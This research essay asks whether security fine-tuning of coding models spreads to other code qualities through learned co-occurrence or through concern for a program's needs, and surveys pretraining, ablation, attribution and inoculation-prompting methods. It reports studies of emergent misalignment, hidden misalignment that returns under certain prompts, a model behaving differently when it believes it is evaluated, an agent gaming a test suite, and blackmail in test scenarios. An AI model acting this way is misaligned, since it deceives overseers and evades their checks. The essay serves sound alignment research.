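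A positive result could still reflect correlation. Careful programmers presumably read documentation and act on what it implies, and a model could have learned that general habit as part of a source type. The test rules out an association with the particular requirement, but not one with conscientious work in general.

### Correlation in prose

Qualities that seldom appear together in public code may still appear together in public prose. Style guides, textbooks and job advertisements describe good code as secure, readable, fast and well tested, and the ISO/IEC standard lists nine quality characteristics side by side. Language models learn from this prose as well as from code, so security training could make a model's code more like the "good code" that people describe, even if few repositories match the description.

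In the regression, this would raise transfer in dimensions with little or no association in code, and the remainder could look like concern. A second predictor can help:

transfer in dimension j = a + b × code association + c × prose association + error.

The prose association could be measured as how much more often documents about secure code mention the other quality than other programming documents do. But if this association is about equal for every tested quality, its effect is too, and it becomes part of a. The test therefore needs some qualities that general advice seldom mentions, and constant-time execution may be one.

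The stronger designs also help, because prose that praises documentation would lead a model to document the throwaway script too, and no prose describes the invented library.

### Languages and project types

Associations between code qualities differ by language and kind of project, so a single correlation for all public code could predict the wrong changes. For example, documentation and security might be correlated across the whole corpus only because web frameworks have more of both than student exercises do, with no correlation within either group.

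What a model learns in one language also carries over unevenly to others. A reward model that Paul and colleagues trained only on Python pairs chose the better program 83% of the time in JavaScript but only about 70% in C# and C++. The associations should therefore come from the same language and type of project as the test programs.

This variation also allows an experiment. If docstrings accompany safe queries in one language but not in another, the co-occurrence explanation predicts different amounts of transfer after the same training. The concern explanation predicts similar gains, as long as the model writes both languages equally well, because a function that other people will maintain needs documentation in either language. This comparison varies the association while keeping the quality and the need for it the same, which comparing documentation with speed cannot do.

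### Skill and missing transfer

A model may be disposed to serve a program's needs but not know how. To separate disposition from skill, the researcher can ask for each quality directly and keep only the tasks on which the model then succeeds. If it writes accessible pages 90% of the time when asked and 20% when not, it has the skill, and the test has room to detect a change. Asking is an imperfect measure of skill, since Manolov and colleagues found that requests for secure code did not reliably remove cryptographic flaws. A few worked examples in the prompt may reveal more of what the model can do.

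A lack of transfer does not by itself refute either view. As with Kadam's Gemma experiment, the training may have taught only the target marker or failed to produce concern, or the effect may have been too small to measure.

A positive control can help narrow down why security training produced no transfer. The researcher trains another copy of the model on whole files from well-maintained repositories, with the docstrings removed, and checks whether its tests, names and error handling improve on new tasks. They should improve, because the training files contain these markers. If they don't, the training was too weak or the measurements were too coarse, and the lack of transfer after security training isn't evidence for or against either explanation.

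## Can changing the training data or the model's internals settle it?

The behavioural tests do not change the pretraining code, so they can show that transfer follows the associations in that code, but not that the associations cause it. To show causation, a researcher would have to change the associations, block the part of the model that might carry them, or trace the transfer to particular training files. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on transfer between code qualities, so the results in this section come from studies of artificial languages, emergent misalignment and other traits.

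### Pretraining on altered code

The most direct method is to pretrain several small models on versions of the same code that differ only in how often two markers occur together. In one version, secure code is documented more often than insecure code. In another, security and documentation are unrelated, and in a third, secure code is documented less often. All three have the same overall amounts of secure code and documentation. The researcher then gives every model the same security training and counts the docstrings each model writes.

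The co-occurrence explanation predicts more docstrings from the first model, no change from the second and fewer from the third, whereas the concern explanation predicts similar gains from all three because the programs' needs are the same. In the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, breaking up the cluster of truthful agents in the pretraining data changed how the model generalised.

It is easy to get the resampling wrong. In the invented two-source data, a researcher could delete some functions and duplicate others until security and documentation were independent:

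| Functions per 1,000 | Original | Resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, documented | 258 | 184.5 |
| Secure, undocumented | 192 | 265.5 |
| Insecure, documented | 152 | 225.5 |
| Insecure, undocumented | 398 | 324.5 |

The correlation within single functions is now zero, but the two kinds of project still differ. In well-maintained projects, 86% of functions are documented and 69% are secure, compared with 24% and 36% in the others. After a model reads one secure function, its estimate of the chance that the next function in the file has a docstring should still rise from 41% to about 50%, which is more than half of the original 16-point rise.

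The researcher therefore has to break the association across projects as well as within functions. One way is to delete docstrings until every project has the same docstring rate, and to delete the same number at random from the comparison corpus. Adding docstrings written by a language model would be riskier, because they might have a recognisable style.

### A synthetic testbed

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports the closest existing experiment, which varied the pretraining data of small models and measured how far the effects of later training spread. The experiment used an invented language in which each idea can appear as several different short strings. A prompt is a chain of three to six ideas from one of eight domains, and a task is a rule for choosing the answer from that chain. Every task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, they are the first and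 last ideas in the chain. The researchers called the last "aligned" and the first "misaligned", although neither is better.

They pretrained four copies of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design, from scratch for 15,000 optimisation steps. Misaligned answers made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the pretraining examples. They then trained each model for 3,000 steps on aligned answers in all 96 combinations of domain and task. Finally, they trained it for eight steps on misaligned answers in a single combination and counted misaligned answers in the other 95. They did this once with the easiest task and once with the hardest, which was to list every idea in the chain that belonged to a hidden set.

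| Task used in the final training | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Divided by the rate in the trained combination |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15% to 18% at every share | About 0.27 to 0.31 at every share |
| Hardest | About 7% at the lowest share, 15% at the highest | About 0.20 at the lowest share, 0.37 at the highest |

The adjustment in the last column matters because a model that learned the misaligned answer more thoroughly in the trained combination might also give it more often elsewhere. On the hardest task, the spread grew even after this adjustment. Pretraining data can affect how far the effects of narrow training spread, at least when the task is hard.

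Each share was tested with only one model, so some of the trend could be chance. The spread is also measured as the raw rate of misaligned answers, not the increase over the aligned model, and a model pretrained only on misaligned answers might keep more of them through the alignment stage. But the easy-task runs started from the same four aligned models and showed no trend, so leftover misaligned answers probably don't explain much of the rise.

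The experiment is only an analogy to code quality, mainly because it varied how common one kind of answer was rather than which answers occurred together. The answer type was chosen separately for each pretraining example, so a misaligned answer in one task did not make one in another task more likely. Misalignment still spread between tasks. In a simpler version with six tasks, training on one task raised misaligned answers by 59 to 78 percentage points in another and by almost nothing in a third. The researchers suggest that transfer was strongest between tasks with similar rules, although the task with almost no transfer involved counting, as the trained task did.

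So transfer may not need co-occurrence in the pretraining data. The alignment stage could have linked the tasks by teaching the aligned answer in all of them at once, or the tasks could share some internal computation. Similarly, validating an argument in code and describing it in a docstring both require working out what the argument is for, so practice at one might help with the other even if the two never appeared in the same repository.

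The artificial tasks also had no users and no consequences, so a model had no needs to respond to and no way to show concern. A version for code would keep the frequency of each marker fixed, vary how often the markers occur together, and include programs that serve different needs.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method that Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the model's activations instead of its data. The researcher finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to an unwanted concept and removes it throughout fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn the task without using it. If *h* is the model's activations at some point and *v* is the direction, scaled to length one, the model continues with

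h′ = h − (h · v) v.

For example, activations of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0) would leave (0, 4).

Chen and colleagues' (2025) method for finding persona vectors could supply the direction. As Li and colleagues describe it, Chen's team compared a model's activations under an evil system prompt with those under a kind one. For code, the researcher could take the model's average activations on functions from well-maintained repositories and subtract its average activations on functions from neglected ones. Both sets of functions should do similar jobs, have similar lengths and contain no docstrings or database queries. Otherwise, the direction might represent one of the markers in the experiment instead of a type of source.

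If this "well-maintained repository" direction causes the transfer, a model fine-tuned without it should still learn to write safe queries but add fewer docstrings. Removing a random direction should not have this effect. The researcher also needs to check that the model can still write docstrings on request, because removing the direction might have damaged that skill.

Even a clean result would be hard to interpret, because people who maintain repositories well presumably also think about what their programs need. The same direction could therefore carry both an estimate of the source and a disposition to serve those needs, and a drop in docstrings after ablation would fit either explanation. The invented library for battery-powered sensors could help separate them. If the ablation removed the extra docstrings but the model still used the documentation to save power, the direction would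 seem to carry the usual markers but not the disposition. If both gains disappeared, the result would be ambiguous.

Directions can also be less general than they look. Li and colleagues found that removing a direction taken from another model made misalignment worse. They also compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo 3.1, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, the directions from medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46. A direction found in web applications might therefore be the wrong one for numerical scripts.

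A failed ablation is also hard to interpret because a direction can evidently be enough to cause a behaviour without being the only thing that sustains it. In the six-task version of the synthetic testbed, adding one direction at five times its natural strength cut the aligned model's share of aligned answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting the same direction from the misaligned model raised its share only from 55% to 64%. However, the researchers made these changes after training, and removing a direction during training might work better.

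### Tracing transfer to training files

Data attribution estimates which training examples contributed to a behaviour. The classic method uses influence functions, which start from gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. If training on a certain file would change them in a way that also makes a docstring more likely, the file gets a high score for that docstring:

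influence = g(behaviour) · H⁻¹ · g(file).

Here *g* is a gradient and *H* is a matrix that describes how the slope of the model's error changes as the weights change. For a large language model, *H* is far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it or leave it out and compare the gradients directly.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used the simpler comparison to study emergent misalignment. They measured how closely the gradient of each of the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples from the original experiments matched the gradients of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

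| Model | Before insecure-code training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

After fine-tuning, the method linked insecure code with harmful answers on unrelated subjects, especially in Mistral. Before fine-tuning, the link was faint in Qwen and slightly reversed in Mistral, although we would expect to see it there if the models had learned it in pretraining. Either fine-tuning created much of the link, or the method was too coarse to detect it earlier. The second explanation is plausible because the method uses gradients from only the last four blocks of the network. In a check on mathematics problems, it scored only 0.684 at predicting which ones a model would newly solve after training. Li and colleagues did find signs of the later spread in models' activations before fine-tuning.

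The scores also depend on which model's harmful answers are used. When the misaligned Qwen model scored the examples against Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the figure fell to 0.247, meaning that secure examples usually scored as more harmful.

The best evidence that such scores pick out examples that matter comes from deleting those examples before training. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, against a set of unsafe answers. They deleted the closest 20% and trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 47.7% to 37% on Qwen and from 38% to 30% on Llama. Deleting 40% gave no benefit on Llama, where the rate was 39%.

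These experiments scored fine-tuning data, but the co-occurrence explanation is about the files a model saw in pretraining. To test it, a researcher would score each pretraining file by its effect on the *extra* docstrings that appear after security training, which could be measured as the difference in docstrings between the security-trained model and its control copy. Scoring files by their effect on docstrings in general would be misleading, because any well-documented file would score high.

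It might seem that the transfer should trace back only to files that are both secure and documented. But files with neither marker strengthen the association too, since they teach the model that insecure code tends to lack docstrings. That is why, in the earlier filtering example, deleting the functions with neither marker reversed the correlation. Files with only one marker weaken it. The researcher should therefore compare all four groups:

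(both − documented only) − (secure only − neither).

Suppose the average score is 5 for files with both markers, 4 for files with only documentation, 2 for files with only security, and 1 for files with neither. The result is then 5 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 0. Files with both markers score highest, but only because each marker contributes separately. If they scored 8 instead, the result would be 3, which would support the co-occurrence explanation. The concern explanation doesn't predict this pattern. It might predict high scores for material that explains why a program needs something, such as code reviews and design notes.

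A source type may also consist of millions of files that each have a tiny effect, in which case the individual scores could be mostly noise. A convincing result would require deleting the high-scoring files and pretraining again, which is also what makes the altered-corpus experiment expensive.

### Supplying the explanation in the prompt

Inoculation prompting needs no access to the model's internals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a sentence describing an unwanted trait to the training prompts, then left it out when they tested the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, the model learned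 to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. The prompt largely controlled which trait the model kept, even though the two appeared together in every training example.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Prompting also works for a trait that the examples only imply. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed almost no broad misalignment. A placebo prompt that was worded like a successful one but didn't mention flawed code did not prevent the misalignment.

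Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a misleading correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive and all the others were neutral or negative. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Describing the correlation in the training prompts recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost by learning it, while naming the wrong feature helped much less.

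For code, the right sentence to add to the prompt depends on the training examples. If the secure examples also contain docstrings, "This project requires docstrings" explains their presence, and the model has less reason to learn docstrings directly. Any remaining increase in docstrings is more likely to be real transfer. In the opening case, neither version of the fragment has a docstring, so that sentence would be false, and training with it could teach the model to ignore such requirements. The prompt should instead account for the safe query by naming the code's source, as in "This code comes from a well-maintained repository."

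The two-source numbers show why this should work if the co-occurrence explanation is right. Without the sentence, one secure function raises documentation by about 16 points. If the sentence has already raised the probability of a well-maintained source to 95%, one secure function raises that probability only to 98% and documentation by about 2 points.

A smaller spread would not rule out the concern explanation, though. A sentence such as "The security team requires parameterised queries" should reduce the spread under either explanation, because a rule explains the safe query without a careful project or a concerned author. Comparing the sentence about the repository with one like "The author works out what each program needs" would be more informative. The sentence about the repository should reduce the spread more than the one about the author if the co-occurrence explanation is right,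 and less if the concern explanation is.

The two sentences overlap in meaning, but another experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests a way to separate them. They first taught a small Qwen model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish, then used only the names as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" worked less well than mentioning capitals directly. A researcher could similarly teach a model about two invented projects, one whose code always has the usual marks of good maintenance, even in throwaway scripts, and one whose code fits each program's needs, then use the project names as prompts. Since even "Alice" worked poorly, a failure with the project names would be weak evidence.

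The prompt's wording needs checking before training. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out a behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. In one of their experiments, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made a prompt much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to draw out harmful traits often failed to do so, possibly because models refuse harmful requests. A coding model is unlikely to refuse to write docstrings. But if the sentence about the repository doesn't make it write more of them before training, that sentence can't account for the transfer.

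### When the spread is only hidden

A smaller spread can also mean that the behaviour now appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested models that looked safe after inoculation prompting and found that some system prompts brought the misalignment back. These included harmless prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt, and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The teaching control for emergent misalignment has the same weakness, since GPT-4.1 trained on that control's data became misaligned when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

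Later work found similar effects. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the misbehaviour during an earlier stage of training. Mentioning the word at test time raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other questions. The score often rose even when the sentence containing the word was negated. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were better at bringing back a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the training context. This is a correlation, measured on two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

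A test of docstrings should therefore be run with no prompt, with the training sentence, with a harmless sentence of the same form, and with one of the opposite meaning. If the extra docstrings return under the harmless sentence, the training has made the transfer conditional instead of preventing it. The same check would be useful without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. An evaluation that never resembles the training fragments could miss transfer between code qualities in the same way.

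### Cost and access

| Method | What the researcher needs | Main cost | Use on a closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered corpora | Control of pretraining | A pretraining run for each corpus | Only by the developer, at very high cost |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | The model's weights and activations | A fine-tuning run for each direction and control | Only by the developer |
| Data attribution | Gradients and the pretraining files | Scoring every file, then retraining as a check | Only by the developer |
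| Inoculation prompting | A way to fine-tune the model | A fine-tuning run for each prompt | By outsiders, if the company offers fine-tuning |

Tan and colleagues ran their GPT-4.1 experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the model's weights. Attribution takes little compute for fine-tuning data but much more for pretraining data. Reddy and colleagues scored their 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a billion files would take about 45 days, and a larger model would take longer.

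Changing the training data gives the strongest evidence about cause, but outsiders can afford to do it only for small models, which may be unable to work out what a program needs. If transfer disappeared from a small model when the markers were made independent of one another, this would show that co-occurrence had caused it there. It would be weak evidence about whether a frontier model also has concern. If transfer persisted in the small model, that would be more surprising, and shared skills would be a more likely cause than concern.

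Open models with public training data, such as Olmo, are a reasonable compromise. They are large enough to write useful programs, and a researcher can use the same model to count associations in the pretraining files, remove directions during fine-tuning and compare inoculation prompts. If all three methods pointed to the same source type, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to flaws in any one of them.

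## Could learned correlation itself amount to concern?

Suppose a researcher pretrained models on code altered so that security and documentation were unrelated, and the extra docstrings disappeared. This would show where the transfer came from. It wouldn't show whether a model trained on ordinary code is disposed to work out what a program needs, because a model could acquire that disposition by learning correlations, just as a person can become honest by copying honest parents.

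There are three main views of how the correlation and concern explanations relate. On the rivalry view, evidence for one is evidence against the other. On the origin view, a model comes to have concern through correlation. On the degree view, no sharp line separates the two, and what matters is how closely a model's code follows the reasons for quality. The views differ on a program its user will soon throw away.

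### A prototype to delete tomorrow

A user who pays per token asks a model for a rough booking page to show the sales team this afternoon, and mentions that they will delete it tomorrow. The page will be online during the meeting and will read from a copy of the real customer list so that the demo looks realistic. If the page takes 3,000 tokens and tests and documentation would take another 5,000, adding them would more than double the bill, and nobody would use them.

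The database query still needs to be safe, because if someone uses it to steal the customers' addresses this afternoon, deleting the page tomorrow won't undo the theft. Good code for this user has a safe query but no test suite or documentation.

A model that relied on a single source type would handle this combination poorly. In the two-source example, suppose the word "prototype" makes a well-maintained source as unlikely as the throwaway-script request did. The model then writes less documentation, which saves the user money, but secure code also falls from 45% to 32.5%. Security training would make the query safer, but it would also bring back some of the unwanted documentation, as it did with the script.

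### Habits without reasons

The rivalry view rests on failures like this. When good code departs from what is common, a model that still follows the common pattern isn't responding to the program's needs. The view therefore predicts that a model relying on correlation will write tests the user doesn't want, or drop the safe query along with the tests.

Coding agents can add too much. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines a category of "overengineered" patches, which contain abstractions, configuration options or groundwork for future extensions that the problem doesn't require. These can all be good practice in a long-lived project. The definition relies partly on comparison with a reference solution, though, so it could also penalise a useful addition that the reference lacks.

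Agents can also pass tests without producing the quality that passing is meant to indicate. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to write a software library. When the agent could use the test suite as it worked, it passed the tests by writing what they checked into a throwaway demo, and left the library unused or missing. This is only an analogy, because the agent was responding to a check rather than repeating a habit from public repositories.

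The rivalry view would be hard to defend if a model kept getting cases like the prototype right even though experiments had traced its behaviour to correlations in its pretraining data. A defender could reply that the model had learned this exception too, but if every success can be explained this way, the view no longer predicts anything. Its defenders have to specify in advance which correlations count. If only correlations between markers in code count, the view is testable and probably right, because a model can't work out from the usual pairing of tests with safe queries that the prototype needs one without the other.

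### Characters who have reasons

Models also learn from code reviews, commit messages and forum answers in which people explain why they tested one program and not another. A model that has learned their reasons should predict this text better. According to the origin view, a model could learn what careful engineers are trying to achieve in this way, as well as what their code looks like.

Marks and colleagues make the general argument with a story that a pretrained Claude model completed. In it, Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference, and he gives her a lukewarm one because he wants the job himself. The researchers argue that writing this requires modeling what both characters want. They also note that pretrained models can write high-quality code but often don't, because it isn't always the most probable continuation. If later training draws out this ability by selecting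 a careful engineer as the character the model plays, the model might take on the engineer's reasons for being careful as well as the habits.

It is less clear who or what would then have the concern. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus, distinguishes the network that predicts text from the characters that appear in the text. It argues that the network doesn't want what its characters want, since it would just as readily produce a character with the opposite goals. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) similarly describes a chatbot as playing a role, with no beliefs or goals of its own. On both accounts, any concern about the user's bill would belong to the engineer character.

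Thrift saves real money even if it belongs to a character the model is playing. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about deception, noting that people whom a chatbot tricks into sending real money would get little comfort from learning that it was playing a role. The role does matter for reliability, because the concern might disappear when the character changes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario that tempted an AI to sabotage research. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

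Training after pretraining may also blur the separation between network and character, as Shanahan and colleagues warned when writing about pretrained models. Marks and colleagues later had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a harmless dice problem (heads) and a request for help with poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Training the assistant seems to have affected how the model writes the user's lines as well as the assistant's, but Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle how far the character explains the model's behaviour.

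The best evidence that reasons matter comes from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in tests that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmail. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this to only 15%. When the examples were more likely to include an explanation of the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma, worked just as well. This result is especially relevant because the model learned to give reasons in one setting and then behaved better in another.

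The study was about ethics, and the examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways. For code, the origin view predicts that security fixes would work better with explanations of what each check protects than without them. A model that had learned the reasons should keep the safe query in the prototype and leave out the tests.

However, a model can take on a character's habits even when there is no good reason for them. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. The written description was enough to change a quality marker, even though being evaluated doesn't make type hints more useful to a program. A model could similarly learn "careful engineer" as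 a list of traits, some of them spurious, like the formal tone that Joshi and colleagues worried about in truthful text.

Asking the model for its reasons won't settle the matter either. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. It doesn't choose an object at the start, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Likewise, when a model leaves out the tests and then mentions tomorrow's deletion, that reason may fit the choice without having caused it. Changing the deletion date and checking whether the code changes would provide better evidence.

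If a model correctly explained why tests would waste this user's money but wrote them anyway, that would count against the origin view. A single failure could reflect a lack of skill, just as an author may fail to write a clever character convincingly. But if the model leaves out tests when asked and otherwise keeps writing them, its knowledge of the reason isn't guiding its code.

### How closely does the code follow the reason?

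On the degree view, the useful measurement is how much the code changes when the reason for a quality changes but its usual signs stay the same. In the example, the word "prototype" is a sign that tests are unnecessary, and the page's short life is the reason. The two don't always occur together, since people keep some prototypes for years and delete some production services within a day. The table gives invented rates at which a model writes tests.

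| What the user calls the page | Deleted tomorrow | Used for five years |
|---|---|---|
| "Prototype" | 10% | 30% |
| "Production service" | 70% | 90% |

Changing the label raises the rate by 60 percentage points, while changing the page's lifetime, which is the reason to test, raises it by only 20. On the degree view, this would count as a little concern about testing. A model with more concern would respond mainly to the lifetime.

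Someone might object that "I'll delete it tomorrow" is also just a phrase that tends to accompany untested code. This is consistent with the degree view. But a user can express the same reason in countless ways, such as by mentioning that the server shuts down at midnight. The more of these unfamiliar cues a model handles correctly, the less its behaviour looks like a fixed set of habits.

A single score for concern could still mislead, because a model may be better at adding what a program needs than at leaving out what it doesn't. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two sides of engineering judgement in a benchmark of 60 tasks. Some cases reward an agent for noticing a danger that the request didn't mention, and others for doing only what is necessary. The best model passed 52.2% of its attempts, but this figure barely measures restraint, because only 14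 of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt concern practical judgement, the category that includes avoiding needless complexity. Heiner and colleagues also built every task around a failure by a leading model, so the pass rates don't represent performance on ordinary work.

There is some evidence that newer models handle comments and documentation better. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the standing instructions for its coding agent used to ban long docstrings and discourage comments. For newer models, Anthropic replaced this rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code. It also cut more than 80% of the instructions overall and reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic attributes the change to better judgement in the newer models, but this is a company's claim about its own product. Matching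 the surrounding code is also itself a way of following signs, and the instruction gives no guidance for a prototype in an empty folder, where there is no code to match.

If models tended to respond to a reason either fully or not at all, this would count against the degree view and suggest a difference in kind. The view would also fail if small changes in wording made the same model look concerned in one test and indifferent in the next. Until someone finds either pattern, the degree view seems the most useful of the three, because researchers can measure responsiveness to a reason without first agreeing on what concern is.

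### An apprentice who learns habits first

Human engineers often begin with habits as well. An apprentice tests and documents every function because a senior colleague said to, without seeing the point. Months later, a test catches a mistake that would have taken a weekend to fix, and the apprentice starts to understand the rule. Eventually the apprentice can also tell when to ignore it. We wouldn't call this engineer's concern fake because it began as imitation, which supports the origin view.

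The comparison fails in several ways. The apprentice has to work with the code afterwards, whereas pretraining only rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and the model never has to repair an untested program. Later training can add consequences, but they are often the wrong ones. For example, an analyzer that penalises every missing docstring does so even in a file that is about to be deleted.

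A model also doesn't need to learn the habits before the reasons, because its pretraining data contains textbooks and code reviews as well as code. It learns careless habits as well as careful ones. An apprentice who understands why queries must be safe will usually remember this even in a badly kept project, but Sun and colleagues' agents often reproduced flaws from the surrounding code, even though they could identify those flaws when asked to review it.

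We also need more evidence to credit a model with understanding than to credit a person with it. If an apprentice skips the tests for one prototype and gives a sensible reason, we can reasonably expect good judgement about the next one, because few apprentices have seen enough prototypes to rely on memory. A model may have seen thousands, so handling a familiar kind of prototype well is much weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.
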